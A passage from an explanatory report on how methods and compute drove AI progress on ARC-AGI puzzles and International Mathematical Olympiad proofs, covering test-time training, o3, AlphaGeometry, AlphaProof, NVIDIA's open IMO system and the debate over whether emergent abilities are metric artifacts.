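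1. It takes one of the example pairs, hides the output and treats it as a test question. A task with three examples yields three practice puzzles with known answers.
2. It makes many variants of these puzzles by rotating and flipping the grids, swapping colours and changing the order of the examples.
3. It trains briefly on the variants.
4. It answers the real question in several rotated and flipped versions, turns the answers back to the original orientation, and submits the most common ones.

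Cole and Osman tested three versions of the LongT5 language model on the private tasks. They trained the small and large versions on only about a tenth of the puzzles because they lacked compute.

| Model | Direct answer | With voting | With test-time training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, a tenth of the puzzles | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Medium, all the puzzles | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large, a tenth of the puzzles | 10% | 18% | 26% |

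Test-time training tripled the medium model's score. The large model scored higher than the medium model without this training but lower with it, so size alone was a poor guide to the final score. The medium model had seen ten times as many practice puzzles as the large one. MindsAI's 2024 competition entry scored 55.5%, although Cole and Osman claim 58% for their final system.

Akyürek and colleagues found similar gains with Meta's Llama models. Test-time training raised the score of a model with 1 billion parameters from 5% to 29% on 80 of the public tasks, and that of a model with 8 billion from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400. The gains were much smaller when the model trained on single pairs instead of whole puzzles, and leaving the rotations and colour changes out of the practice puzzles cut the score by more than half. Larger models did better before test-time training, but afterwards the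 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters scored the same.

These public scores are probably too high. Akyürek and colleagues' model, combined with program search, scored about 62% on the public tasks but 47.5% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize treats a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting.

The ARChitects, who won the 2024 prize with 53.5%, added a better way of choosing between answers. In *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), their system searches for grids to which the model assigns high probability. It uses the same model as several "experts", which score the candidates on differently transformed versions of the puzzle, and prefers answers that remain likely in all versions.

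Chollet and colleagues report that no model had scored above 11% by predicting the output grid directly with fixed weights. This limit is approximate, since their own leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private tasks, and Cole and Osman's large model reached 18% with voting alone. Both scores are still far below the best results with test-time training.

Test-time training may not teach the model new rules. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, Ouellette (2025) trained a small language model on 14 simple grid tasks and tested it on seven others that combined the same operations in new ways. He then removed parts of the method:

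| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model with test-time training | 90% |
| Pretrained model without test-time training | 50% |
| Test-time training without pretraining | 36% |
| The same, without rotations and flips | 10% |

Ouellette concludes that test-time training mainly brings out knowledge the model acquired in pretraining. His experiment covers only simple operations, so his conclusion may not apply to harder ARC tasks. If he is right, test-time training also depended on the scaling of language models, since it needed a pretrained model with enough knowledge.

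Program search and direct prediction tend to solve different tasks. Chollet and his co-authors say that the best entries using only one of them scored around 40%, and that all the top entries in 2024 combined the two.

### Ten dollars against ten thousand

The 2024 competition was close to a test of these methods at different levels of compute. Entries for the main prize ran for up to 12 hours on one graphics processor, which ARC Prize valued at about $10 of compute. On a separate leaderboard, entrants could spend up to $10,000 on commercial models. The best scores were 55.5% on the private tasks with the small budget and 53.6% on the semi-private tasks with the large one, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

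Jeremy Berman held the large-budget record. His system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python programs and revise the best ones over several generations, at about $29 per task (Moghe and Chin, 2026, *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*). The small budget allowed about 10 cents per task.

Test-time training therefore appears to have reduced the compute needed by a factor of several hundred. Chollet and his colleagues concluded that massive compute might not be necessary to beat the test. However, the compute limit applied only to the final run. The ARChitects developed their method on a borrowed server with eight much faster processors, and another company had already paid to pretrain their model. Nobody ran both methods at both compute budgets, so the exact size of the advantage is unknown.

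### What o3-preview did

In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test an early version of o3, now known as o3-preview. OpenAI has published few details of how the model works, and researchers disagree about whether it searches through possible chains of thought or writes them one at a time. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* reports that the model received a simple prompt for each task, answered it several times independently, and apparently submitted the most common answer.

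OpenAI chose two settings for o3, one with 6 samples per task and one with 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model generated about 335,000 tokens per task at the first setting and 57 million at the second. Both figures work out to roughly 56,000 tokens per sample, which shows that the settings differed only in the number of samples. The second setting used 172 times as much compute, according to ARC Prize, and the score rose from 75.7% to 87.5%.

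The 6-sample run stayed within the $10,000 limit and beat Berman's entry by 22 points, so a larger test-time budget doesn't explain o3-preview's lead over earlier entries. But OpenAI had trained it on 300 of the 400 public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without this training for comparison. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* argues that such training goes against the test's original idea that a solver should need little or no practice on it. Most of o3-preview's rivals had more such training, though. MindsAI, for example, had trained its entry on the public evaluation set and on artificial puzzles.

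### Could more compute have solved it without o3?

In ARC Prize's post about o3, Chollet wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." But he and his colleagues also estimated that an approach like Greenblatt's, which used GPT-4o without further training, could reach 85% by writing about 100 million programs per task.

The table compares this estimate with the measured gains of o3-preview. The last row uses log-odds, as in the FrontierMath comparison.

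| | GPT-4o writing programs | o3-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 43% with 2,048 programs | 75.7% with 6 samples |
| Final score | 85% with 100 million programs (estimated) | 87.5% with 1,024 samples (measured) |
| Increase in compute | about 49,000-fold | 172-fold |
| Doublings | 15.6 | 7.4 |
| Points per doubling | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Log-odds per doubling | 0.13 | 0.11 |

In log-odds, GPT-4o's program search and o3-preview improve at nearly the same rate with extra compute, though the program search seems to benefit more in percentage points. The main difference is that o3-preview started from a much higher score.

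If the score kept rising by 2.7 points with each doubling of the number of programs, program search with GPT-4o would need about 9 million programs per task to match o3-preview's 75.7%. At only 100 tokens per program, that would be 900 million tokens, about 2,700 times as many as o3-preview used. This is a very rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain, because it depends on a long extrapolation and a token from o3-preview may have taken more computation than one from GPT-4o.

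The estimate of 100 million programs per task is uncertain. It extrapolates from a range of 1 to 2,048 programs, which is 11 doublings, and reaching 100 million takes almost 16 more. The gains could also shrink as a system tries more programs, because it will find more that fit all the examples but give the wrong answer to the test question. Chollet and colleagues' cost estimate of several million dollars for 100 tasks may also be too low. Those tasks would require 10 billion programs, so even $10 million would allow only a tenth of a cent for each.

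Chollet's claim holds up better if it refers to larger versions of the same model that answer directly. Language models' scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o in four years. In *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, ARC Prize lists later models without reasoning training, such as xAI's Grok 3 at 5.5% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 4.4%. Scores this low are a weak basis for predicting how well far larger models would score, as the estimate of 10^35 parameters for MATH showed. But nothing suggests that a larger model of this kind would have approached 85% at an affordable price.

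On the old-method check, direct prompting therefore had no practical chance of success, while program search might eventually have succeeded, but at a cost nobody would have paid. At similar test-time budgets, test-time training and o3-preview both did much better than these older methods, so the method clearly mattered.

The scores of other reasoning models make it less clear which part of o3 was responsible for its result. OpenAI's o1-preview scored only 18% on the semi-private tasks, and DeepSeek R1 scored 15.8%. Reinforcement learning on reasoning had greatly improved scores on mathematics competitions, but on these puzzles the first reasoning models did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When o1-preview appeared, ARC Prize wrote that progress still required new ideas. Three months later, o3-preview scored more than four times as high as o1-preview.

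OpenAI hasn't explained what changed between o1 and o3. If o3 was mostly o1 with more reinforcement learning and more attempts per question, the last jump came from scaling a method that was only a few months old. ARC Prize (2025) later compared the importance of reasoning systems to that of the invention of large language models.

### The released o3 and ARC-AGI-2

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium, the model returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the rest as wrong. At high, it failed on so many tasks that ARC Prize published no official score. It scored 60.8% at that setting in a later test.

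OpenAI confirmed that it had released a different model. The released model could also process images, used less test-time compute, and had been trained further for chat and other products. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC tasks, but the tasks are public, so the model may have seen some of them.

The number of samples probably explains only part of the gap. Going from 6 samples to 1 is about 2.6 halvings, which would lower o3-preview's score by around 4 points at its measured rate, to about 72%. The remaining gap of at least 11 points must come from other differences, such as the training on ARC tasks or the length of the reasoning. No published experiment separates their effects.

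In March 2025, ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it as having the same format with more complex tasks and a more even distribution of difficulty. The new tasks often require several steps that depend on one another, and the designers tried to exclude tasks that brute-force search could solve. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, collected results on both versions and describe a two- to threefold drop across every type of method. The drop was much less uniform than that:

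| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects, 2024 and 2025 entries | 53.5% | 16.5% | 3.2 |
| MindsAI, 2024 and 2025 entries | 55.5% | 12.6% | 4.4 |
| Released o3, medium | 53% | 2.9% | 18 |
| Released o3, high | 60.8% | 6.5% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 84.6% | 1.1 |

The released o3's score fell far more from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 than the scores of teams that used test-time training, although these teams had also adapted their 2025 entries to the new tasks. The average test-taker scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, nearly the same as the average on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, and a panel of experts solved every ARC-AGI-2 task. The two studies tested different people, but the comparison suggests that ARC-AGI-2 is harder mainly for machines.

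The lower scores on the new version are partly by design, since ARC Prize built it after seeing which methods worked on the old one. But they also mean that a 53% score on ARC-AGI-1 gave forecasters very little information about how a system would do on similar puzzles with longer chains of steps. By early 2026, the best systems had closed most of the gap. Vahdati and colleagues caution that they can't tell how much of this gain came from better reasoning and how much from exposure to the tasks or training aimed at the test.

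Entries with strict compute limits scored lower. The best entry in the 2025 competition, from the team NVARC, scored 24.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at about 20 cents per task, according to ARC Prize. Vahdati and colleagues note that the leading teams needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach their scores.

### The price of a solved puzzle

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so its costs are estimates. For the 6-sample setting, ARC Prize first estimated about $20 per task, then $200 based on another OpenAI model's prices, and finally $26. The method behind the $26 estimate puts the 1,024-sample setting at about $4,560 per task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve them.

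A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, which Vahdati and colleagues describe as a 390-fold fall in cost. They attribute most of the fall to systems making fewer parallel attempts, and the preview's two prices support this. Cutting the preview's samples from 1,024 to 6 had already reduced its cost about 175-fold, while lowering its score by 12 points. GPT-5.2 Pro cost only about 2.2 times less than the 6-sample setting, though it scored 15 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% at $1.88 per task, which was 14 times cheaper than the 6-sample setting and less than ARC Prize had paid people.

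Smaller systems also became much better. One network with only 7 million parameters reached 45%, and program search became far cheaper as the underlying models improved. Moghe and Chin used DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, with reasoning mode off. Asked directly, it solved 15.5% of the public evaluation tasks. They then had five copies of the model look for the pattern and write notes, which the model used to write and test programs. With five candidate programs per task, this system solved 57.5% at $0.25 per task. Greenblatt's system had solved 42% of the same tasks with thousands of programs. Letting the model look for patterns again after a failed program raised the score to 67.25% and the cost to $0.62 per task.

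DeepSeek's earlier training may have included the public tasks, and ARC Prize hasn't verified the results on hidden tasks. The training also included reinforcement learning on reasoning, so the model wasn't comparable with GPT-4o even with its reasoning mode off.

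## The International Mathematical Olympiad: from formal provers to written proofs

A program can check an ARC grid or a FrontierMath answer almost instantly, but the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires proofs. The IMO, first held in 1959, is the leading mathematics competition for school students. AI systems reached silver-medal level in 2024 and gold-medal level in 2025, using very different methods.

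### The contest and its marking

Each country sends up to six students, who work alone on six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each day's three problems. The subjects are algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. Graders give each solution 0 to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. According to Epoch AI, graders give partial credit sparingly, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, so the cutoff depends on how the students do. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten contests up to 2024, and the other seven required five.

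Proofs are harder to mark than answers because two correct proofs may look nothing alike, and one false step can invalidate a long argument. This affects training as well as testing. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought mostly rewards correct final answers, which a model can reach by faulty reasoning, as Lewkowycz and colleagues found when they read Minerva's solutions. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of mathematics benchmarks that check only the answer. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems appear, had the leading models write full proofs for that year's US olympiad. None reached 25%, although such models already matched strong students on AIME, where only the answer counts.

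One way around this is to write proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Google DeepMind did this for its first olympiad systems, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof.

### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a symbolic engine. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra to the known facts until it proves the statement or can derive nothing new. Many olympiad proofs need a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. To prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, for example, one can add the midpoint of the base, which splits the triangle into two matching halves. The engine can't try every possible point because there are infinitely many, so the language model suggests one and the engine runs again with it. This repeats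 until the engine finds a proof or the system runs out of attempts.

Very few human geometry proofs existed in a form a computer could read, so DeepMind generated its own. It created nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, let the engine derive everything it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts it needed. Some proofs relied on points that the conclusion didn't involve, and those points served as examples of useful constructions. The resulting training set had 100 million theorems, about 9 million of which used such constructions.

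Trinh and colleagues tested several systems on 30 geometry problems from IMO contests since 2000:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique and the previous record | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with constructions from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

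This is unusually good evidence on the same-compute check, because the engine with hand-written rules ran on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's test-time compute. AlphaGeometry also solved 21 problems with less than 2% of its search budget, and the same number when trained on a fifth of the data. The learned suggestions caused most of the gain, much as learned judgement did in Go.

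The improvements in AlphaGeometry 2, the version DeepMind used at the 2024 contest, are harder to attribute. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it had about ten times as much training data, an engine about a hundred times faster, and a new way for separate searches to share what they had found. It solved 83% of the IMO's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the first version. (The 30-problem test left out problems that the engine's language couldn't express, which probably explains why the first version did better there.)

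### AlphaProof

AlphaProof handles the other subjects. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A Lean proof is usually a series of tactics, short commands that change what remains to be proved. To prove that there is a prime larger than n, for instance, one can begin with a tactic that introduces the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. A proof that Lean accepts is correct, so training can reward it without a human grader.

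A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of the proof, proposes tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search like AlphaGo's then tries the proposals. A state that needs an estimated T more steps has the value

Q = γ^(T − 1), where γ is a number below 1.

With γ = 0.9, a state one step from the end is worth 1, and a state 11 steps away is worth 0.35. Some tactics split the goal into parts that all need proofs. The search then concentrates on the part that looks hardest, and T counts only the steps in the longest part. If two parts need 3 and 8 steps, T is 8 instead of 11, which encourages AlphaProof to divide problems evenly.

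DeepMind trained the network in four stages:

1. **Pretraining.** The network learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. **Fine-tuning.** It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from Lean proofs written by people.
3. **Translation.** A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.
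4. **Reinforcement learning.** AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements and trained the network on the ones it found, repeating the cycle as AlphaGo Zero did.

AlphaProof needed the translation stage because a theorem prover has to practise on many different problems, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. On a sample of 50 IMO problems, the translator's first attempt was right only 60% of the time. But mistranslated problems are still useful for practice, because AlphaProof can prove or disprove them.

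Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days and reinforcement learning about 80,000 (4,000 chips for 20 days). Training also made search much more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations each, and Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. On the old-method check, more search with a less trained network would therefore not have been enough.

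For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the test. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on them with the same reinforcement learning until it can prove the original. This resembles test-time training on ARC puzzles but uses far more compute.

The table shows how the share of solved problems rose with test-time compute on two problem sets. The first has 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry. The second comes from the Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates.

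| Average compute per problem | Method | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues credit training on variants with solving problems that more search could not. On the IMO problems, each doubling of compute added about 1.2 points during search, 1.5 in the switch to training on variants, and 1.3 during further training. These gains are so similar that they could come from the extra compute alone. However, the results for search stop at 12 TPU-hours, and search might have levelled off soon after. The Putnam results are less regular and don't settle the question.

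The comparison with other Lean provers is clearer. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which appeared after the 2024 contest, solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems, while AlphaProof solved 27.9% with two minutes on one chip. The two systems' training budgets probably differed greatly, and Hubert and colleagues say training on AlphaProof's scale is probably beyond most academic groups. AlphaProof therefore looks like another new method that needed scale.

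### Silver in 2024

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one below the gold cutoff. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the IMO's rules.

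The systems didn't work under the students' conditions. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and one combinatorics problem was too awkward for them to translate on the first day. DeepMind's automatic translator translated the three problems that AlphaProof solved, but only in a side experiment. AlphaProof also needed two to three days of training on variants for each solution, while the students had four and a half hours for three problems.

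Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers for each of these, and AlphaProof ruled out wrong ones by disproving them. On Problems 1 and 2 it eliminated at least 98% of the wrong answers within ten minutes each, but on Problem 6 it eliminated only 7%.

Epoch AI was unimpressed by AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6. A person would normally prove a series of general facts about the function in the question. AlphaProof instead repeatedly applied the given condition in a long case-by-case argument, an approach Epoch doubted would work on most interesting mathematics. Combinatorics problems rarely allow this approach, and both problems AlphaProof failed were in combinatorics. On past combinatorics problems, it solved only 20.3% even after training on variants, compared with over 70% in algebra and number theory.

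### Gold in 2025

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, just enough for gold, with language models that read the problems as printed and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. According to Willison, both solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed Problem 6.

Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and IT-Online reports that IMO coordinators graded and certified it by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI's score is self-reported. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that an experimental reasoning model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. OpenAI also said that it used general-purpose techniques and did not build the model for the IMO. Neither company has published how much compute its system used.

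At the 2025 contest, a system from the company Harmonic solved the same five problems as the two language models, but with formal proofs, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). By then, a gold-level score was possible with either formal proofs or proofs in ordinary language.

### A loop around public models

Soon after the contest, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reported matching the companies' results with publicly available models. In its method, a model writes a proof, checks it for errors and revises it, then repeats the process. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, this solved five of the six problems, for a reported accuracy of about 85.7%, which corresponds to 36 points.

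MathArena had already tested the same models with a simpler use of extra compute. Each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem, compared them in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% this way, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

Much of the difference is probably because a loop can repair a flawed proof, while choosing the best of 32 flawed proofs still yields a flawed one. MathArena judged that only minor logical errors kept Gemini 2.5 Pro from full marks on two of the 2025 problems.

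The loop's results are still weaker evidence than an official score. Huang and Yang ran their loop when the problems were already public, so they could have adjusted the prompts to suit the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the contest and can't have trained on its problems, but GPT-5 came out afterwards. In August 2025, Epoch noted that nobody had independently verified the claim for Gemini. The loop may also have used much more compute than the knockout tournament, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

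### Did the 2025 problems show a new capability?

Epoch argued that the two gold medals revealed little about progress because of the mix of problems. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the six problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50, where 50 means "brutal". Since 2000, only one other contest had had as many as five problems rated 25 or lower. AI systems had already solved harder problems than these five. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that an earlier version of Deep Think had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30. The five solved problems were therefore too easy to show a new capability, and the sixth was too hard for any system.

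The weak point in this argument is that the ratings measure difficulty for people. Problem 1 had the lowest rating, but none of the public models that MathArena tested solved it. It concerns lines covering a triangular set of points, and people solve it by noticing that one line must cover a whole side of the triangle. The models from Google and OpenAI needed paragraphs of algebra to prove this. At least one of the five problems was therefore not easy for AI systems.

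Huang and Yang's result, if it holds up, supports Epoch on this point. A public model that could solve five problems with a better loop already had the necessary ability, and the companies' systems may mainly have used that ability more reliably. Epoch regarded reliability as the real achievement, because the models had only one submission per problem and made no logical errors in five proofs. The risk of an error grows with each proof, as it does with each step of a solution, so raising the success rate per proof from 60% to 95% raises the chance of five flawless proofs from 8% to 77%. That improvement would be enough to turn a middling score into a gold medal without any new kind of mathematics.

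Epoch's conclusion is therefore probably right about whether models could solve harder problems than before. It is less convincing about how far their proofs could be trusted, which had changed a great deal since the US olympiad in March.

### NVIDIA's open system in 2026

Google and OpenAI disclosed too little about their 2025 systems for anyone to separate the effect of method from that of compute. NVIDIA published much more about its 2026 entry. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe a system built on the open language model Nemotron 3 Ultra, which works in ordinary language without Lean, other tools or internet access. It uses three versions of the model:

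- the ordinary release;
- a fine-tuned version, which trained on about 415,000 proofs, corrections and judgements of proofs that a DeepSeek model had written;
- an RL version, which trained with reinforcement learning on 9,597 proof problems.

For the RL version, NVIDIA chose problems that the ordinary model solved in one to three of four attempts, so that training had both successes and failures to compare. A language model judged the proofs.

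At the contest, the system tackled each problem as follows:

1. The three versions write 384 proofs, using eight prompts that encourage different strategies.
2. The fine-tuned and RL versions each judge every proof eight times. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements give full marks.
3. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the best, attaches the criticisms, and has the three versions write 192 revised proofs. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to eight rounds in total.
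4. All three versions grade the finalists on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submits the one with the highest average.

The official graders gave the system 30 points, one more than the gold cutoff. The table shows the compute for each problem in GPU-hours.

| Problem | Points | Compute until the submitted proof | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 479 | 670 |
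| 3 | 1 | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 613 | 1,246 |
| Total | 30 | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The system used about 610 GPU-hours to find its four complete solutions. It used more than half of its total compute on Problems 3 and 6, which together earned 2 points, and it needed at least one of those points for gold. Its 30 points would not have earned gold in 2025, when the cutoff was 35, so medal colour is a poor way to compare systems from different years.

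These figures cover only the contest. Reinforcement learning ran on 272 machines with four GPUs each, which would use 4,800 GPU-hours in under four and a half hours, and NVIDIA also had to pretrain the original model. As with AlphaProof, most of the compute probably went into training.

### More attempts or a different model

Moshkov and colleagues compared ways of spending compute on 30 other olympiad problems, worth 210 points. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 marked the proofs. The table covers only the first round, before any revisions. The token counts include only tokens spent writing proofs, and the last column shows the jury's score for the top-ranked proof of each problem.

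| Attempts per problem | Tokens | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL version, 128 | 0.76 billion | 13 | 135 |
| RL version, 256 | 1.59 billion | 14 | 139 |
| Fine-tuned version, 128 | 1.60 billion | 11 | 127 |
| RL version, 128, and fine-tuned version, 64 | 1.55 billion | 15 | 159 |
| RL version, 128, and fine-tuned version, 128 | 2.36 billion | 18 | 159 |

Doubling the RL version's attempts added 4 points. Using about the same number of tokens on the fine-tuned version instead added 24 points, even though that version was worse on its own. Five problems had accepted proofs only from the fine-tuned version, and doubling the RL version's attempts solved just one of them. The fine-tuned version may have solved different problems partly because it imitated proofs from a DeepSeek model, in which case the gain also depended on another company's training compute.

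Revising proofs also worked better than writing more of them. When the RL version ran alone for the full eight rounds, it scored 180 points, about 45 more than the best proofs from its first 128 attempts in the table. Eight rounds involve at most eight times as many attempts, or three doublings. At 4 points per doubling, the extra attempts would have added about 12 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts and rules for accepting proofs.

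Specialised training mattered less once the model could revise its work. After eight rounds, the ordinary version scored 162, the fine-tuned version 165, the RL version 180 and the full system, which combined all three, 188. The full system used more compute than the single versions, so its 8-point lead over the RL version isn't purely an effect of method. The ordinary version was probably at a disadvantage too, because NVIDIA chose the test problems partly by how hard that version had found them and included ten it had failed to solve.

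More elaborate methods did not help. In one experiment, NVIDIA gave the model lessons drawn from all earlier attempts at a problem. The model made faster progress at first, but after ten rounds it had produced accepted proofs for 42 of 51 problems, compared with 44 for the simple loop. Another version saved compute by discarding weak-looking proofs early. In 44% of the cases NVIDIA examined, it discarded the attempt that the simple loop had later turned into an accepted proof.

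### What extra time achieved

NVIDIA let the system continue after the contest deadline. It made no progress on Problem 3, but it found a better solution to Problem 6 after almost eight and a half hours and about 890 more GPU-hours. Independent mathematicians gave this solution 4 points without having the official marking scheme. That mark would have raised the total from the official score of 30 to 33.

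The system's judgement of its own proofs limits what more compute can achieve. Its internal scores at the deadline implied about 32 points, as did a later assessment by the jury of other companies' models. Both gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6. The strict acceptance rule helps. In NVIDIA's test, requiring only 14 of the 16 judgements to give full marks raised the share of wrong proofs accepted from 1% to 17%. But all three versions gave full marks in every judgement to one wrong proof, whose answer a counterexample refutes. Running the same judges more often would probably not have caught that mistake.

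## When a sudden jump comes from the way scores are measured

A metric artifact is an apparent jump or plateau in scores that results from the scoring rule or the test conditions rather than from a change in the system. One common source is a rule that gives no credit for partly correct solutions. Epoch AI awards one point or none for each FrontierMath problem, and an ARC grid counts only if every cell is right.

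### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

Small differences in accuracy per step mattered in the ten-step solutions on MATH, and they matter more in longer problems. If a problem takes 30 independent steps and a single mistake makes the answer wrong, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves about 4% of such problems. At 97% per step, it solves about 40%.

The table follows six invented models, each of which makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

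| Model | Mistakes per step | Average steps right, out of 30 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24.0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 27.0 | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 29.3 | 47% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 29.6 | 69% |
| 6 | 0.625% | 29.8 | 83% |

Mistakes fall at a constant rate, but the share of solved problems stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Gains in the number of correct steps, by contrast, shrink from the start. A small test exaggerates the jump, because the first model would score exactly zero on 100 problems about 88% of the time. Real solvers can notice and repair their mistakes, so the steps aren't independent and these figures are only a rough guide.

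### The debate about emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 scored almost zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did so until it reached 68 billion.

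A benchmark with flat scores can seem to need a new method when a larger model is enough. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example. Its developers suspected its architecture or training objective, but PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed. But on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Better training data may be the reason.

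Wei and his co-authors knew that scoring could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they also measured the loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They still considered scoring an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tasks that don't require a long answer, and because the loss didn't predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

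Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the metrics cause most such jumps. In their model, the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, and an answer counts only if all L of its tokens are right:

accuracy(N) ≈ exp(−L · (N/c)^α), where c and α are constants and α is negative.

A larger L moves this curve to the right on a logarithmic scale of model size, without changing its shape. If α is −0.5, a 30-token answer needs 900 times as many parameters as a one-token answer to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy on the long answer therefore stays near zero at model sizes where accuracy on the short answer is already improving.

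They tested this explanation in three ways:

- **Arithmetic.** GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy jumped on the longer answers, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell steadily with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model turned out to be better than chance.
- **BIG-Bench.** More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and his co-authors used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.
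- **Images.** They produced apparent jumps in image networks, which had no reputation for them, by choosing suitably sharp metrics.

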